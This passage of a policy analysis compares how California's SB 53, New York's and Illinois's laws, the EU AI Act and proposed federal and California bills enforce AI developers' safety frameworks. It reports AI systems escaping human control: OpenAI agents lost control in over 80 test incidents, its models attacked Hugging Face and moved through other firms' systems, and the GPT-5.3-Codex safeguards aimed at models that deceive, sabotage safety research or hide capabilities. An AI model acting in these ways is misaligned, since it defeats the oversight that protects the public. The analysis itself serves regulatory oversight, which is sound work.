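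Legislators could reduce the conflict by treating stricter and weaker thresholds differently. A company could tighten a threshold immediately but would have to publish any loosening, with evidence, before it took effect. It also couldn't apply the looser version to a model it had already tested. Some revisions would be hard to classify because they are stricter about one risk and weaker about another. OpenAI's 2025 revision, for example, added self-improvement and dropped persuasion. Somebody would have to compare the two versions risk by risk, and SB 53 doesn't assign that job to any state office.

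Advance notice alone wouldn't stop a company from promising very little in its first framework. To prevent that, the law would have to require a specific response to each threshold, such as stopping training, restricting access or delaying release. New York's new office probably couldn't choose either the thresholds or the responses, so a company could still choose a weak response, such as holding a meeting, even for its most dangerous threshold.

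## Who checks compliance and what the penalties are

California doesn't require any official to check whether a large developer followed its own safety framework. The state's attorney general can sue a company that didn't, for up to $1 million per violation, but first has to learn of the violation. New York will allow larger fines for repeat violations from 2027, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. The European Commission can already demand documents, test a model itself and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. As of early December 2026, neither California nor the Commission appears to have fined anyone under these rules.

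### California's attorney general

Under the California Legislature's text, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or send in a "compliant document" that the law requires;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement of a kind the law prohibits;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- breaks its own framework.

The penalty depends on how severe the violation is. Only the attorney general can sue for it.

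Because of the word "compliant", the attorney general could sue over a framework that fails to describe thresholds properly, even if the company had done nothing dangerous. But the threshold clause is vague, so the company would have a serious defence.

The list of violations that SB 53 penalizes leaves out the yearly review of the framework and the duty to keep unredacted copies for five years. A company that skipped its review would risk a fine only if it had promised the review in its framework, as OpenAI has. The penalties also apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must report incidents and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no fine for breaking either rule.

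SB 53 does not expressly allow a court to make a company fix its framework, add a missing safeguard or withdraw a model. Apart from its whistleblower rules, the law provides only monetary remedies.

### False statements and honest mistakes

SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. A company could break these rules in a blog post or an interview as well as in an official filing.

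A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so a claim that an executive sincerely repeats isn't exempt if a quick check would have disproved it.

The exemption covers only statements. Suppose Company A, the invented firm with a threshold of 4 successes among 40 volunteers, records 3 successes when there were really 5. It announces that the model is below the threshold and releases it without the safeguards it had promised. The announcement may be exempt if the miscount was understandable. But the release still violated the company's framework. Good faith isn't a defence to that violation, though it could persuade a court that the violation was less severe and deserved a smaller fine.

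### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An accusation made about six weeks after SB 53 took effect might have tested this distinction. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but was activating "the associated safeguards" anyway.

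The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put some of the required safeguards in place before the release. As Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026), the framework called for these safeguards to protect against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do.

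The two sides disagreed about when the framework required them. OpenAI said they were needed only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. It had concluded from indirect tests and its experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this.

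Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company couldn't prove that the new one lacked autonomy. The group also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

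If the framework required these safeguards for every model with High cyber capability, OpenAI broke it, whatever the company believed at the time. Its later statement that it had complied could still be exempt as a reasonable, good-faith reading. SB 53 doesn't specify how a court should read an ambiguous framework. Reading it in the company's favor would reward unclear drafting, since the company wrote the framework and can revise it at any time. But a judge might hesitate to fine a company for breaking an unclear rule. The attorney general would also have to show that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework in February, and that GPT-5.3-Codex was trained with enough computation to count as a frontier model.

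The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but it would not confirm or deny an investigation. It doesn't appear to have taken public action over the model since. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because, in his summary, SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it.

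### The state's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta took OpenAI to court over its models' attack on Hugging Face, but not to seek a penalty under SB 53. His office opened an investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of that month. The office said in its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

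California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. Several allegations resemble violations of SB 53, including that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about how closely it monitored its tests.

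The older laws have practical advantages for the state. To win under SB 53, Bonta would have to show that the broken policies were part of OpenAI's legal framework, or that the misleading statements concerned catastrophic risk. He might also have to prove how much computation went into experimental models. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in general. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants restitution, any profits from the alleged practices, and court orders to end those practices. SB 53 provides for none of these.

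The state is also asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. That could come to very little or a great deal, depending on how the court counts. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If each incident were one violation by each defendant, the penalty for 80 would be:

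80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The total would be much larger if the court counted every misleading message that reached the public as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, at $1,250 per violation, for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

The suit also shows how hard it is to investigate a developer from outside. The state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents and refused to give investigators detailed information about all of them. It says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, disputed this account, saying that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major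 laboratory had found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

Private groups are also trying to use the Unfair Competition Law. In November, Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies over a series of incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, not penalties. California courts often treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice under this law, which could give private plaintiffs an indirect way to enforce SB 53. SB 53 gives the attorney general exclusive authority only over the civil penalty, so its text does not rule out such a claim. The plaintiffs would still have to show that they had lost money or property,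 which is difficult when the complaint is that a company ignored its own threshold.

### New York and Illinois

New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the original act set these limits at $10 million and $30 million. The amended act penalizes much the same failures as California's law and expressly rules out private lawsuits.

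The new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the act, but it can impose only one kind of fine itself. If a large developer operates in New York without filing the required statement about its identity and ownership, the office can charge it $1,000 a day after a hearing, plus any unpaid fees. To penalize a company for breaking its framework, the attorney general has to sue.

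Illinois uses the same two-step maximum penalty as New York and gives its attorney general sole authority to enforce the act. Levi and colleagues list failure to hire an auditor among the violations. Neither state has enforced its law yet, because neither law is in force.

### What an Illinois auditor can certify

Earlier versions of SB 53 included independent audits, but California's legislature removed them before passing the bill. The annual audit in Illinois covers compliance with the act's section on frameworks. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards. The act entitles the auditor to all necessary materials, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

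The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", assesses its internal controls and recommends improvements. The assessment covers whether the developer has given senior staff the authority to carry out the framework. This could expose the common problem of a safety team that has written duties but no power to delay a release.

Company A would be fairly easy to audit. An auditor could read the records of its volunteer trials, confirm that the company ran one before every release, count the successes and check that the company then put the promised safeguards in place. An auditor with access to the raw records should catch the miscount of 3 instead of 5.

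Company B, the invented firm that adopts "proportionate safeguards" when its experts judge that a model's risk has changed "significantly", would give the auditor much less to check. The auditor could confirm that the experts had met, recorded a judgement and approved some safeguards. The auditor could also object that the framework was too vague to satisfy the act, or recommend defining "significantly" so that future audits could test it. If the auditor accepted the wording, Company B would be easy to certify, since a signed memo for each model might be enough evidence.

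Neither audit would judge whether the threshold was set at the right level. If Company A raised its threshold to 36 successes out of 40 and followed it exactly, it could receive a perfect report. Its customers might take the report as evidence that the model was safe, although the auditor had only confirmed that the company did what it had promised. Auditors embedded inside developers, as some have proposed, would have a closer view, but they would still need a standard for judging the threshold.

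The phrase "substantially complied" could allow some failures to go unreported. According to Levi and colleagues' summary of the act, the auditor must explain each deviation if the developer has not substantially complied. An auditor who found one missed test among a dozen releases might decide that the developer had substantially complied and leave the missed test out of the report.

The developer has 30 days to redact the report, publish it with a summary and send the redacted copy to the state. DLA Piper points out that the act gives no state body an explicit right to the full version, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. The attorney general could probably subpoena the full version, but would first need a reason to suspect that the redactions were hiding something.

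After a bad report, the attorney general still has to bring a case before the company can be fined. The report would make that case much easier because the state would start with an expert's description of what went wrong, whereas California has to gather the same evidence from outside the company.

### The European Commission and its AI Office

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after most of the duties it enforces did. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

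The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach of the AI Act, such as a failure to assess and mitigate a systemic risk under Article 55. Departing from the voluntary Code of Practice isn't an offence in itself, but the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the fine.

The Commission also has powers of investigation that the state laws don't provide. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can:

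- demand documents and information from the provider;
- evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to the source code;
- require the provider to add mitigations, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Refusing access to the model, or giving incomplete or misleading answers, can also lead to a fine. If OpenAI had answered the AI Office the way California alleges it answered Bonta, it could have been fined up to 3% of its turnover for those answers alone.

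These powers also let the AI Office question the threshold itself. It could repeat Company A's trial, find that 35 of 40 novices succeeded, and argue that a company that accepts this result hasn't mitigated the risk. An Illinois auditor has no comparable standard to apply. The AI Office's argument would still be contested, because Article 55 doesn't specify how much risk is too much.

By the autumn of 2026, the AI Office had used only the first of these powers, by sending requests for information in August. No fine against a model provider has become public. Four months is a short time for a case of this kind, since the Commission must give a company its preliminary findings and a chance to reply before fining it. The company can then appeal the fine to the EU's Court of Justice.

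| | Who enforces | Maximum fine | Routine outside check | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | None | No known SB 53 penalty; suit against OpenAI under older laws |
| New York, from 2027 | Attorney general; state office for missing disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million | None | Not in force |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Annual audit from 2028 | Not in force |
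| EU | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None fixed; the Commission can test models | Requests for information; no known fine |

### Whether the fines are large enough to deter

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. Over 92 days, that is about $128,000 a minute. The next table compares that revenue with several maximum fines, including the $10 million maximum in an earlier version of SB 53.

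| Maximum fine | Amount | Time for Anthropic to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| Earlier version of SB 53 | $10 million | 78 minutes |
| EU, 3% of a year's turnover at this rate | About $2 billion | 11 days |

The EU's maximum fine is a percentage of revenue, so it grows with the company, while California's is a fixed amount. If Anthropic's revenue doubled, the EU's maximum would still equal 11 days of revenue, but California's would equal four minutes.

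The penalty is better compared with what a company gains from breaking its framework than with its total revenue. Suppose a company of Anthropic's size has a new model that would raise its revenue by 1%, or about $1.85 million a day. If it skips the month of safety tests it promised and releases the model 30 days early, it takes in about $55 million in extra revenue.

Whether the fine exceeds that gain depends on what counts as one violation, which SB 53 doesn't define. If the early release is a single violation, the company pays at most $1 million and comes out far ahead. If each day is a separate violation, the maximum is $30 million, still less than the gain. Under New York's or Illinois's maximums, counting by the day would give:

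$1 million + (29 × $3 million) = $88 million

Skipping the tests would clearly lose the company money only in this last case, and only if the company expected the state to discover the breach and win. With a one-in-three chance of that, the expected fine falls to about $29 million. These figures overstate the company's gain because they leave out the cost of serving customers, but the gap between the gain and the fine under California's law is too wide for this to matter much.

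Besides a fine, a lawsuit can drive away customers, force a company to hand over internal emails, and give other plaintiffs evidence. Companies that sell to banks and hospitals have particular reason to avoid a court finding that they ignored their own safety rules. This may be why OpenAI answered the Midas Project's complaint in detail, even though the maximum fine for a single violation was trivial.

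Raising the state fines alone could also backfire, because companies would have more reason to promise less. A fine of 3% of turnover would give Company A a strong reason to copy Company B's framework. This is less of a problem in the EU, where companies are fined for breaching duties set by the Act, not by the companies themselves. An American state that wanted larger fines would do better to set minimum contents for threshold statements first, which New York's office may be able to do by rule.

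### Who can safely report a violation

Without audits, California depends heavily on employees to reveal when a developer breaks its commitments. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", defined as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This clearly includes members of the safety team, but it probably excludes most of the engineers who train the model, as well as sales staff who might hear that executives had brought a release forward. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors. Removing them was a significant loss, because developers hire outside specialists to attack their models to find weaknesses.

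A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own reports.

The protection is strong for the people it covers. An employee who sues need only show that the report contributed to a dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share reports every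 quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

Employees outside the narrow definition still have some protection, because SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower law. That law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of a statute to the government, so a sales manager could safely report that Company A had released a model without its promised safeguards. But it may not protect employees who report dangers that don't break any law. If an engineer outside the safety team believes that Company A's threshold of 36 out of 40 is reckless, the engineer may have no protection for reporting it, because setting such a threshold is probably legal, even though a colleague on the safety team could rely on SB 53 to make the same report.

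Illinois adopted California's whistleblower rules, and New York's act has none. The EU's protection is broader in that it also covers contractors and other outside workers, because Article 87 of the AI Act applies the general EU whistleblower directive to reports of infringements.

From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual report on the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. If the first report shows almost no disclosures, it will be hard to tell whether companies are keeping their promises or the law protects too few people.

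### Building the capacity to verify

Someone must also be able to judge the evidence that employees, auditors and companies provide. The "trust but verify" approach in the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote depends on government bodies verifying companies' claims. But SB 53 doesn't authorise the Office of Emergency Services to inspect a developer, interview its staff or test a model. The attorney general can issue subpoenas, but the OpenAI case has shown the difficulties with them.

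The Carnegie report advises California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations able to check safety claims, and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends preparing for AI that automates AI research, which could make capabilities advance faster than officials can assess them. Officials will also need a way to sort incident reports so that they don't have to read dozens of minor ones before reaching a serious one.

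The state could verify some claims without repeating a developer's tests, which would cost far more than California has planned to spend. To check Company A's claim that 3 of 40 volunteers succeeded, it would need the trial's raw records, a biologist to judge whether the stand-in task was realistic, and a statistician to examine the margin of error. A small team could do this for a few models each year, but not for Company B, whose experts produced no comparable records. This is another reason to decide what a threshold statement must contain before spending heavily on checking it.

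New York and Illinois can pay for such a team by charging large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws. California's SB 53 has no such fee, so the state has to find the money in its general budget. Virginia, which has no comparable law, has ordered a study of whether the state should use independent verification organisations, according to DLA Piper.

Regulators may find it harder to hire staff than to get funding, because few people understand these tests well and the companies want to hire them too. Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie report, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who worked on the report and helped lead the study behind SB 53, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI.

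## Federal preemption and bills to amend the state laws

No federal rule requires AI developers to publish risk thresholds. Congress could create such a duty or preempt the state ones. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would preempt them for three years. California legislators, by contrast, introduced bills on 7 December 2026 that would put state evaluators inside the largest developers, let officials suspend a dangerous model, and limit how much computing power goes into AI research. None of these proposals has changed what developers must publish.

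### How federal law can displace SB 53

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by including a clause that bars states from regulating a subject. Courts can also find preemption without such a clause if nobody could obey both laws, if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose, or if Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for state rules.

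A federal duty to publish thresholds wouldn't automatically displace California's, because a developer could satisfy both with one document. Congress would probably have to add an express preemption clause to override the state duty.

California's legislature prepared for federal preemption with a closing provision of SB 53, under which the act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The provision changes little, since federal law would prevail anyway, but the words "to the extent" preserve whatever is not preempted. If Congress displaced only the state's incident-reporting requirement, for example, the threshold clause would remain in force.

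### Executive orders and the White House Accord

President Trump can't cancel state laws by executive order, but he has used one to put pressure on the states. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (11 December 2025), directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous.

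Two of its instructions are directly relevant to thresholds. The Commerce Department had to identify state laws that may violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. No such standard appears to be in force, and it is doubtful that Congress has given the commission the authority to adopt one.

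The Justice Department doesn't appear to have sued over SB 53 by early December 2026. If it sued, it could argue that the law burdens interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's pork rules in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost.

A free-speech challenge would be more dangerous. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that requiring it to state which AI capabilities are dangerous also compels an opinion. California could reply that SB 53 requires companies to describe safety practices they already follow, and that such a description is closer to a product warning than to a position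 in a political dispute. That reply is fairly strong for the current clause, but it would be weaker if the state required companies to publish a justification for their thresholds, which the EU's Code requires them to give to the regulator.

Another order, from June 2026, created a voluntary framework under which developers share models with the government before release, for national security and cybersecurity assessment. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Officials can therefore keep a model off the market, but the order doesn't require anyone to tell the public what level of risk would prompt that.

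The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed under it to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Those standards could affect thresholds indirectly, because the state laws require developers to describe how they incorporate national standards and industry best practices into their frameworks. If the Accord's standards specified what evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold, California's law would require a company to explain how it had dealt with them. Standards that covered only who signs off on a release would not affect thresholds.

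### What the Great American AI Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It runs to 269 pages, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and takes much of its section on frontier models from state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with those laws. Under the draft, large developers would have to publish a framework that covers their thresholds for catastrophic risk, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days. A developer could probably reuse most of the framework it publishes under California law.

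The biggest change is that a large developer would have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to check that document, within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The verifier would see unredacted material and assess whether the company's framework and safeguards were adequate to deal with catastrophic risk and whether the company had complied with the law.

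An Illinois auditor will report only on compliance, but a federal verifier could also object to the threshold itself. For example, the verifier could object if Company A, the hypothetical firm that tests its models on 40 novices, set its threshold at 36 successes.

Verifiers would need a common idea of what is adequate, or companies would look for the most lenient verifier. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says that the draft defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". SB 53 doesn't use this term. But Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would task the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation with making voluntary standards. Much would therefore depend on how verifiers applied the definition.

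The draft would also close some of the gaps in California's definitions. Casualties wouldn't have to come from a single incident, so a developer couldn't discount two related attacks because each injured fewer than 51 people. Developers would have to report some critical safety incidents that had caused no harm, which would remove the main obstacle to reporting an event like the Hugging Face hack. But the draft leaves out the states' category for models that deceive their developers.

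Each day of a violation would count separately, with a maximum fine of $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation.

### What the three-year preemption would displace

The clause would bar states for three years from adopting, keeping in effect or enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. States could still apply general laws and regulate what happens after deployment, including how companies offer and use AI systems. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the clause to have its greatest effect on the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

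The states' threshold clause would probably be preempted, because it concerns how a company tests a model and decides what to do with it. The transparency report requirement is more likely to survive, since it applies when a company releases a model. But the reports summarise risk assessments that the company made during development, so a court would have to decide whether the requirement regulates development or release.

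New York would lose its requirement to describe thresholds "in detail", and probably its office's power to add to the reporting duties by rule. The US Secretary of Commerce would gain rulemaking power instead. The draft also omits the ownership statements that large developers must file in New York and Illinois. If that duty were also preempted, outsiders would again have no official list of the companies the rules cover.

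California's suit against OpenAI could probably continue, because it relies on the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Using those laws to enforce SB 53 indirectly would be harder, since a company doesn't break the law by ignoring a duty that Congress has preempted.

### Where the federal bills stand

Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that nobody had formally introduced the Great American AI Act. Bills don't carry over to the next Congress, which begins on 3 January 2027, so the act's sponsors would have to introduce it in the new Congress.

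Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to back preemption, according to LawAI. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had led her to support the bill. Few of her colleagues in the House leadership seem to have joined her. The House Democrats' AI commission criticised the draft as inadequate (McGuireWoods, *The Great American AI Act*, 2026), and groups representing industry, civil society and labour also opposed it (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the draft unlikely to get out of committee.

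Obernolte is also named on a separate text from July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would put the development and deployment of frontier AI under federal oversight. Congress has not enacted it either.

### AB 1, the ASSURE Act

California's AB 1 would amend SB 53. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the committee that examined SB 53, and Attorney General Rob Bonta is one of its sponsors. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes AB 1 as SB 53 with embedded evaluators, actual enforcement and a lower compute threshold of 10^25 operations. The bill would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, as a catastrophic risk.

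The compute change would cover models trained with too little compute to fall under the present law, such as one trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. AB 1 would also define a "large" developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). That would cover well-funded start-ups with little revenue, which are not subject to the framework duty today.

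Adding self-improvement to the list of catastrophic risks could change what companies publish about thresholds. OpenAI's voluntary framework has a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but the company left that threshold out of the framework it wrote for SB 53. If AB 1 keeps the existing threshold clause, OpenAI would have to explain in its legally binding framework how it decides that a model's capacity for self-improvement has become dangerous.

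AB 1 would also require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. SB 53 requires a company to review its safeguards only when it decides to release a model or use it "extensively" itself. Newsweek reports that under AB 1 developers would have to "address" severe threats as well as assess them. But Bauer-Kahan's office doesn't mention any risk level that the state would set, so a company might still be able to choose a very lenient threshold and defend it.

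The embedded evaluators would make that harder. The state would assign them to large developers, whereas an Illinois developer will choose and pay its own auditor. An evaluator working inside Company A could watch the volunteer trial, see the 36-success threshold before the company applied it, and warn the state.

AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services respond to such a warning with emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. No existing state law gives an official that power. It could be valuable in an incident like the one in July, when OpenAI's models were moving through other companies' systems. But an office with little experience of AI would have to make decisions under pressure, and a mistaken order could seriously harm a developer.

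Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition would cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026, whether or not anyone was hurt.

### SB 27 and limits on the pace of development

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, goes beyond disclosure. Its author, State Senator Josh Becker, wants to slow the largest developers before their models cross a dangerous threshold. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, examine it in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*.

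It would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. From 1 April 2027, it would impose two limits:

- **A compute cap.** A company could devote only a set percentage of its computing power to frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents.
- **A waiting period.** For a set time after a model's weights last changed, the company could train it, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security, but couldn't use it to automate AI research.

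The bill leaves blank both the maximum share of computing power a company may devote to research and how long it must wait before using a new model to help develop the next. If legislators chose 30% and 90 days, a company that finished a model on 1 May could offer it to customers at once but couldn't use it to work on the next model until 30 July. If the company now devotes 60% of its computing power to research, it would have to halve that share. Once its total computing power had doubled, 30% would provide as much for research as 60% does today.

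Unlike a capability threshold, these limits don't depend on anyone proving that a model is dangerous. This helps while tests remain unreliable, but the cap would also hold back harmless research. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could impose further limits or require that a minimum share of computing power go to safety. It would first have to make findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

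SB 27 would also require companies to publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities and on how they divide computing power between safety, research and customers. The reports would include surveys of employees on how much AI speeds up their work. SB 53 keeps summaries of internal-use risk assessments confidential, so these reports would give the public its first regular, compulsory information about models that companies use only internally.

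Lifland and colleagues worry most about the exemption for models trained with 10^25 operations or fewer. They think a new model below that line can probably already outperform the older, larger models that a company could use during a waiting period of several months. The company could use the small model for its research instead of waiting.

The bill also lets each developer choose how to count operations. Imagine a company with 100 old chips doing research and 100 new ones serving customers. Each old chip performs 3 units of computation. Each new one performs 5 at high numerical precision, or 10 at low precision:

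research share, counting at high precision: 300 ÷ (300 + 500) = 37.5%

research share, counting at low precision: 300 ÷ (300 + 1,000) = 23%

The company would exceed a 30% cap under one method and comply under the other, even if its chips and their workload were the same. Independent verification of the reports wouldn't begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap took effect. Fines could reach the greater of $1 million or an unspecified percentage of global revenue per violation per day.

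An April start would also be difficult. California laws normally take effect the following January, and passing a law that takes effect immediately usually requires a two-thirds vote in both houses.

The next table matches the two proposals to gaps in the present law.

| Gap in SB 53 | AB 1 (proposed) | SB 27 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient models fall below 10^26 operations | Lowers the line to 10^25 | Uses 10^25, but exempts smaller models |
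| Well-funded start-ups have too little revenue to count as "large" | Uses research spending instead | Uses research spending, above $1 billion |
| No routine outside check | State-assigned evaluators | Verification of monthly reports from October 2028 |
| Escapes that hurt nobody go unreported | Report within 24 hours | No comparable change reported |
| No official can stop a dangerous model | Emergency orders | Limits on research and internal use |
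| Developers choose their own thresholds | No state-set level of risk mentioned | Limits that apply without a capability threshold |

Mowshowitz also mentions SB 11, which would impose a moratorium, and SB 13, which he believes would build on AB 1. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that some of the other bills would create criminal liability for developers whose models escape human control. Governor Newsom and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, have expressed support for new rules, though that doesn't commit Becerra to signing any of these bills.

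### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that developers need one set of duties. Representative Erin Houchin, who backed the federal draft, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in a statement in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* sets out the proponents' economic argument that consistent national standards reduce fragmentation and support innovation.

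So far, only three states require companies to disclose risk thresholds, and one careful framework can satisfy all three laws. Deadlines for reporting incidents vary more, from 72 hours in New York and Illinois to 15 days in California, but a company with $500 million in revenue can manage both.

SB 27 makes the argument for federal preemption much stronger. Although a developer can publish different documents in different states, it has to train a given model at a single speed. If New York adopted a lower cap or a different way of counting, the company would in practice have to follow the stricter rule in its research everywhere. Even if California acted alone, its officials would set the pace of an industry whose risks and benefits also affect people who can't vote in California.

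Federal agencies also have classified knowledge about nuclear and biological weapons that states lack, and an evaluator may need it to judge whether a model's answers would help someone build one. This is a good reason for federal testing, but a weaker reason to preempt state laws that make developers publish their thresholds, since California can require a public document without access to classified information.

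### The case for state action

The states' best argument is that Congress has not acted. Bonta told reporters that he was "not holding [his] breath" for federal legislation, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). In July 2025 the Senate also voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to the California Attorney General's Office, state attorneys general have since urged Congress to leave them free to develop new approaches.

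Congress can also draw on the state laws. The federal draft's framework duty closely follows SB 53. The month after the draft came out, the escape of OpenAI's models exposed a weakness in California's incident rules that Congress can now take into account. In the Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and her co-authors say that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

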